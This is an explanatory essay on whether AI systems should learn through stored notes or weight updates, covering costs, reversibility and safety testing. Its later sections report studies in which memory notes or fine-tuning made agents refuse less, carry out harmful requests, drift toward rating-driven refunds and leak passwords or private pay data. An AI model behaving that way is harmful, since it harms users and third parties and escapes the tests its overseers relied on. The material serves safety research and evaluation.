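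Some people expect text notes to be enough, because models keep getting better at writing and using them and context windows keep growing. An office seems unlikely to run out of room, since notes of 50 tokens on each of 10,000 suppliers would fill half of a million-token window, and retrieval could keep most of them out of it. Developers also release a new model every few months, and the office can give its notes to each one. On this view, the notes only need to cover what is particular to the office, because each new model brings the general ability.

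Patel's objection concerns knowledge that is hard to write down. In an example quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025), Patel was working on an essay with a model and rewrote a paragraph. The model then began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had picked up about Patel's taste when the session ended. Patel doubts that a summary could preserve this, and predicts that such summaries "will be brittle in domains outside of software engineering".

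The founders of Engram, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, share this doubt. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they propose putting a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model knows a company as an employee of several years does. They are building a business on that idea. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* goes further, accepting that a model can leave itself notes but claiming that its understanding has to be in the weights.

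The model picked up Patel's taste from text in its context, with its weights frozen, and lost it only when the session ended and the text disappeared. Summaries do lose things, as Dynamic Cheatsheet did when it compressed its notes too far. But the software could also store the rewritten paragraphs and show them to the model the next time, without a summary and without anyone having to put the taste into words. Patel's point is stronger for a job with years of such examples, which would not fit in any context window and which no search would reliably sort.

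The claim about understanding is harder to test, because the writer would have to specify what a model without understanding could not do. GPT-5 worked out altered rules of arithmetic from examples in its prompt and applied them to new questions, which would ordinarily count as some understanding of those rules. The claim is easier to defend for large bodies of new ideas in which each idea depends on the last.

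The best evidence for changing weights to teach hard skills comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who argue that context alone usually cannot match the gains from updating weights. On mathematics, better prompts added little, while training more than doubled the score. Reinforcement learning also beat GEPA on AIME 2025. But these were small models with room to improve, and an office that needs better mathematics can switch to a stronger model instead of training its own. The argument for changing weights is therefore strongest for skills too rare or private to be included in the provider's next release.

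The results are also evidence against a simple rule that facts go in text and skills go in weights. A frozen model learned procedures for Gmail through ACE, and EFRE's separate prompts improved biology results almost as much as reinforcement learning did. Text-based learning did badly at extracting a faint pattern from thousands of share-price predictions, but almost no other method managed that either.

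Dorovatas and colleagues, more than 20 researchers who mostly work on continual learning, take a position between the two camps. They argue that a store of notes must either grow without limit or shrink and lose information, so a system should occasionally train its main model on what it has stored. This training would aim to improve general skills, while individual facts stay in the store. Fast-Slow Training and the sleep framework are early versions of this idea. MetaExp is a partial version because it trains the weights to use notes but not to hold their contents.

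None of these experiments tests tacit knowledge as Patel describes it. A fair test would use a few thousand decisions by an experienced bookkeeper, recorded without reasons. It would compare a strong frozen model that retrieves similar past decisions with the same model fine-tuned on all of them. If the fine-tuned model did clearly better on new suppliers, that would be good evidence for Patel's view. Otherwise, the office could store its past decisions in a file for the frozen model to retrieve, without fine-tuning.

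## What does each way of learning cost, and can it be inspected and undone?

Even if a model using a file of past decisions and a fine-tuned model read invoices equally well, they would cost the accounts office different amounts. A mistake would also be easier to find and remove from the file than from the fine-tuned model's weights.

### The price of rereading

Everything in the context adds computation to every answer. With full attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so reading T tokens takes about T²/2 comparisons in each attention head. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000 and takes 256 times as many comparisons. The rest of the network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so total computation grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

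Servers avoid much of this work through prefix caching, which stores the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with the same text. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) measures the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on school word problems. Each question took 3.2 trillion arithmetic operations without examples, 29.4 trillion with eight worked examples, and 3.3 trillion when the server cached those examples. The stored keys and values took up 216 megabytes instead of 25.

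The paper's own method replaces the examples with stored adjustments to the model's attention outputs. Preparing the adjustments takes as much computation as answering 32 questions with the examples in the prompt. The method saves computation overall after about 36 questions if the server would otherwise reprocess the examples every time, but only after about 5,900 if it would cache them.

Prices follow a similar pattern. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, write the cost of an agent's run as

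cost = U + cC + pO

where U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. On the price lists they cite, c is between 0.025 and 0.1 and p is 5 to 6. Suppose that an agent makes 50 requests with a 1,000-token note in its prompt. The note costs as much as 50,000 fresh tokens without caching and 5,900 with c at 0.1, which is about the price of writing 1,000 tokens of output once. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the savings in more than 500 sessions of research agents with long fixed instructions. Caching cut the bill by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for GPT-5.2.

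The saving depends on the beginning of the prompt staying the same. If the software edits a note, the server must process everything after it again at full price. Removing B tokens therefore pays only if

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

where R is the number of requests still to come and S is the number of tokens after the edit. With B at 1,000, S at 5,000 and c at 0.1, it takes 45 more requests to break even. A system that rewrites its notes after every task, as Dynamic Cheatsheet does, should therefore put them near the end of the prompt.

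Shorter prompts can cost more. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the latest ten tool outputs from agents that fix software bugs, costs fell by 19% to 25% if cached text was priced the same as fresh text, but rose by 87% to 116% if cached text cost a tenth as much. Adding relevant code to the prompt cut the agents' searching by 18% to 34%, but their runs cost 33% to 42% more and the share of bugs they fixed did not measurably increase.

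### Paying per question or paying once

Drawing more answers multiplies the output, which is the expensive part. For an invoice with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, with c at 0.1 and p at 5, one answer costs as much as 4,500 fresh tokens. Twenty answers cost 2,000 + 19 × 200 + 20 × 2,500 = 55,800, about 12 times as much, and the office pays this again for the next invoice.

Training steps at test time also add to the cost of each question. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) estimates the running time as

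T × (forward pass + backward pass) + final forward pass

for T steps, where the backward pass computes the gradient. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, five steps take as long as 15 forward passes before the model even starts on its answer. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, propose stopping early when further steps bring too little. Their method estimates how uncertain the answer still is, starting from 1, and stops before step n if this estimate is above 1/(αn), where α sets the price of a step. With α at 0.1, the uncertainty must have halved by step 20 for training to continue.

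Training on a long text can still take less computation than full attention, because the computation grows in proportion to the text's length. This is why TTT-E2E, the method of Tandon and colleagues, read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than full attention. That speedup applies to the first reading, which later requests can skip by using a cache. Pretraining on 8,000-token texts, the stage that usually takes most of the computation, was 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

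Fine-tuning moves the cost into one training run. If the run costs as much as reading 60 million fresh tokens, and it replaces a 2,000-token cached note that costs as much as 200 fresh tokens per request, it pays for itself after 300,000 requests. A large provider might reach that number in a day, but a single office might never reach it, and would have to train again whenever it moved to a new model.

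### Different weights for every user

A server can answer many people at once because their requests run through the same weights, but test-time training soon gives each request its own. In *RW-TTT*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of a Qwen3-4B model using In-Place TTT to handle eight requests on one graphics processor. Handling the requests one after another produced 29.5 tokens per second in total, and running three copies of the model produced 79.8. Their system, which groups requests that are at the same stage of reading or updating their weights, produced 274.6. All these figures are for test-time training, so they do not measure how much slower it is than a frozen model.

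A finished LoRA for each user is easier to serve because it stays the same during an answer. The server keeps one copy of each large weight matrix W and computes Wx + BAx, where B and A are the user's small matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the LoRA has rank 16, W contains 16.8 million numbers and B and A together contain 131,000, so they add less than 1% to the arithmetic. But keys and values computed with one LoRA are generally invalid with another (Kliukovkin, 2026, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*), so instructions that a server could cache once for everybody would need a separate cached copy for each LoRA.

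The time per token also depends on how large the add-ons are. *Scute* (2026) reports that it rose from 36.7 to 65.1 milliseconds as the number of users went from 1 to 16, each with a large add-on of rank 256. It stayed at about 36 milliseconds on a specialised engine that let users share most of their add-ons' parameters. There is little evidence about thousands of users. Across the 47 systems for which Kliukovkin found a figure, the median number of add-ons in the main test was only 20.

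### Finding a bad lesson and removing it

If an office discovers that its system has learned something wrong, removing everything the system has learned since a certain date is usually much easier than removing that error alone.

| Where the lesson is | What someone can inspect | Removing one lesson | Removing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The answers, if the software logs them | Nothing carries over | Nothing carries over |
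| Stored notes | The text | Delete the note and any notes derived from it | Empty the store |
| Temporary LoRA | Numbers, and the model's behaviour with and without them | No reliable method | Drop the LoRA |
| Lasting change to the weights | Numbers, and the behaviour of the new and old versions | No reliable method | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |

Deleting a note is harder if a model has already merged it with others. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant whose memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Deleting the two original emails would not have removed the range from its memory.

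Weight changes are easier to manage if the software stores them separately. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a server that loads a small set of changed weights for each user's request and restores the originals afterwards. One user's facts cannot leak into another's answers because the two sets are never loaded together, though the published tests did not cover answering several users in one batch. Deleting a user's set removes that user's changes.

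### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety testers usually examine a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and assume that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails if the weights keep changing after release. In its example, a coding assistant learns from user reactions. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without anybody attacking it. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model in use. Testing continuously may not solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests.

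The essay treats stored documents as the easier problem, since someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Refusals also depend on the weights that the updates change, so an update may weaken them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on harmless data, such as school mathematics, made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on tasks they had written themselves became less safe on every comparison. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

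The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it is tested again, logging what it learns, and keeping safety behaviour and new learning in separate parts of the model. It says that none of these measures is fully developed, and that this kind of learning had not yet reached leading models at scale in January 2026.

### Notes can change a frozen model too

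Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that kept notes while the weights of its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed fixed. Over three rounds, it fixed ordinary software bugs and stored the strategies that worked. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

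The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, a Qwen2.5-72B agent that remembered its earlier cases behaved safely for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but they found the incident that set it off in their logs.

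Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out prompt length alone as the reason that adding notes weakens refusals. Their agents used ReasoningBank to collect notes from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

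| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The increase for Claude alone could be chance, but with a different note-keeping method, the rate rose in all 21 comparisons across seven models and three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues think that the notes cover how to finish a task but rarely when to stop. Part of the increase comes from greater ability, though. In a household simulation, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, happened because the notes had corrected the agent's output format, so an action that used to fail now worked. Adding notes about refusals kept the harm down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

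Violations can increase over time without memory being responsible, just as scores can rise without learning. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. To isolate memory's effect, they saved copies of the memory at intervals and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 questions. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored item. On invented medical and university records, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for the designs that searched their whole history most broadly, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept only recent items. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers chose questions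 that tended to cause violations.

Newer models showed the effect as well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents built on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes, then asked them to do ordinary jobs that involved files with passwords. The agents exposed the passwords more often as the notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and software. Opus 4.6 changed least. GPT-5.4 reached two of the 20 jobs (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on another.

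The Oxford argument therefore holds for repair but not for testing. A harmful note is easier to remove than a harmful weight change, but a safety test of a frozen model does not cover the same model with six months of notes. No study has compared the two kinds of drift in one model after the same experience, so it is unclear which is larger. One practical advantage of notes is that software can check them before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the question and the retrieved notes and predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% to 98% of violations on the two sets of invented records, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.
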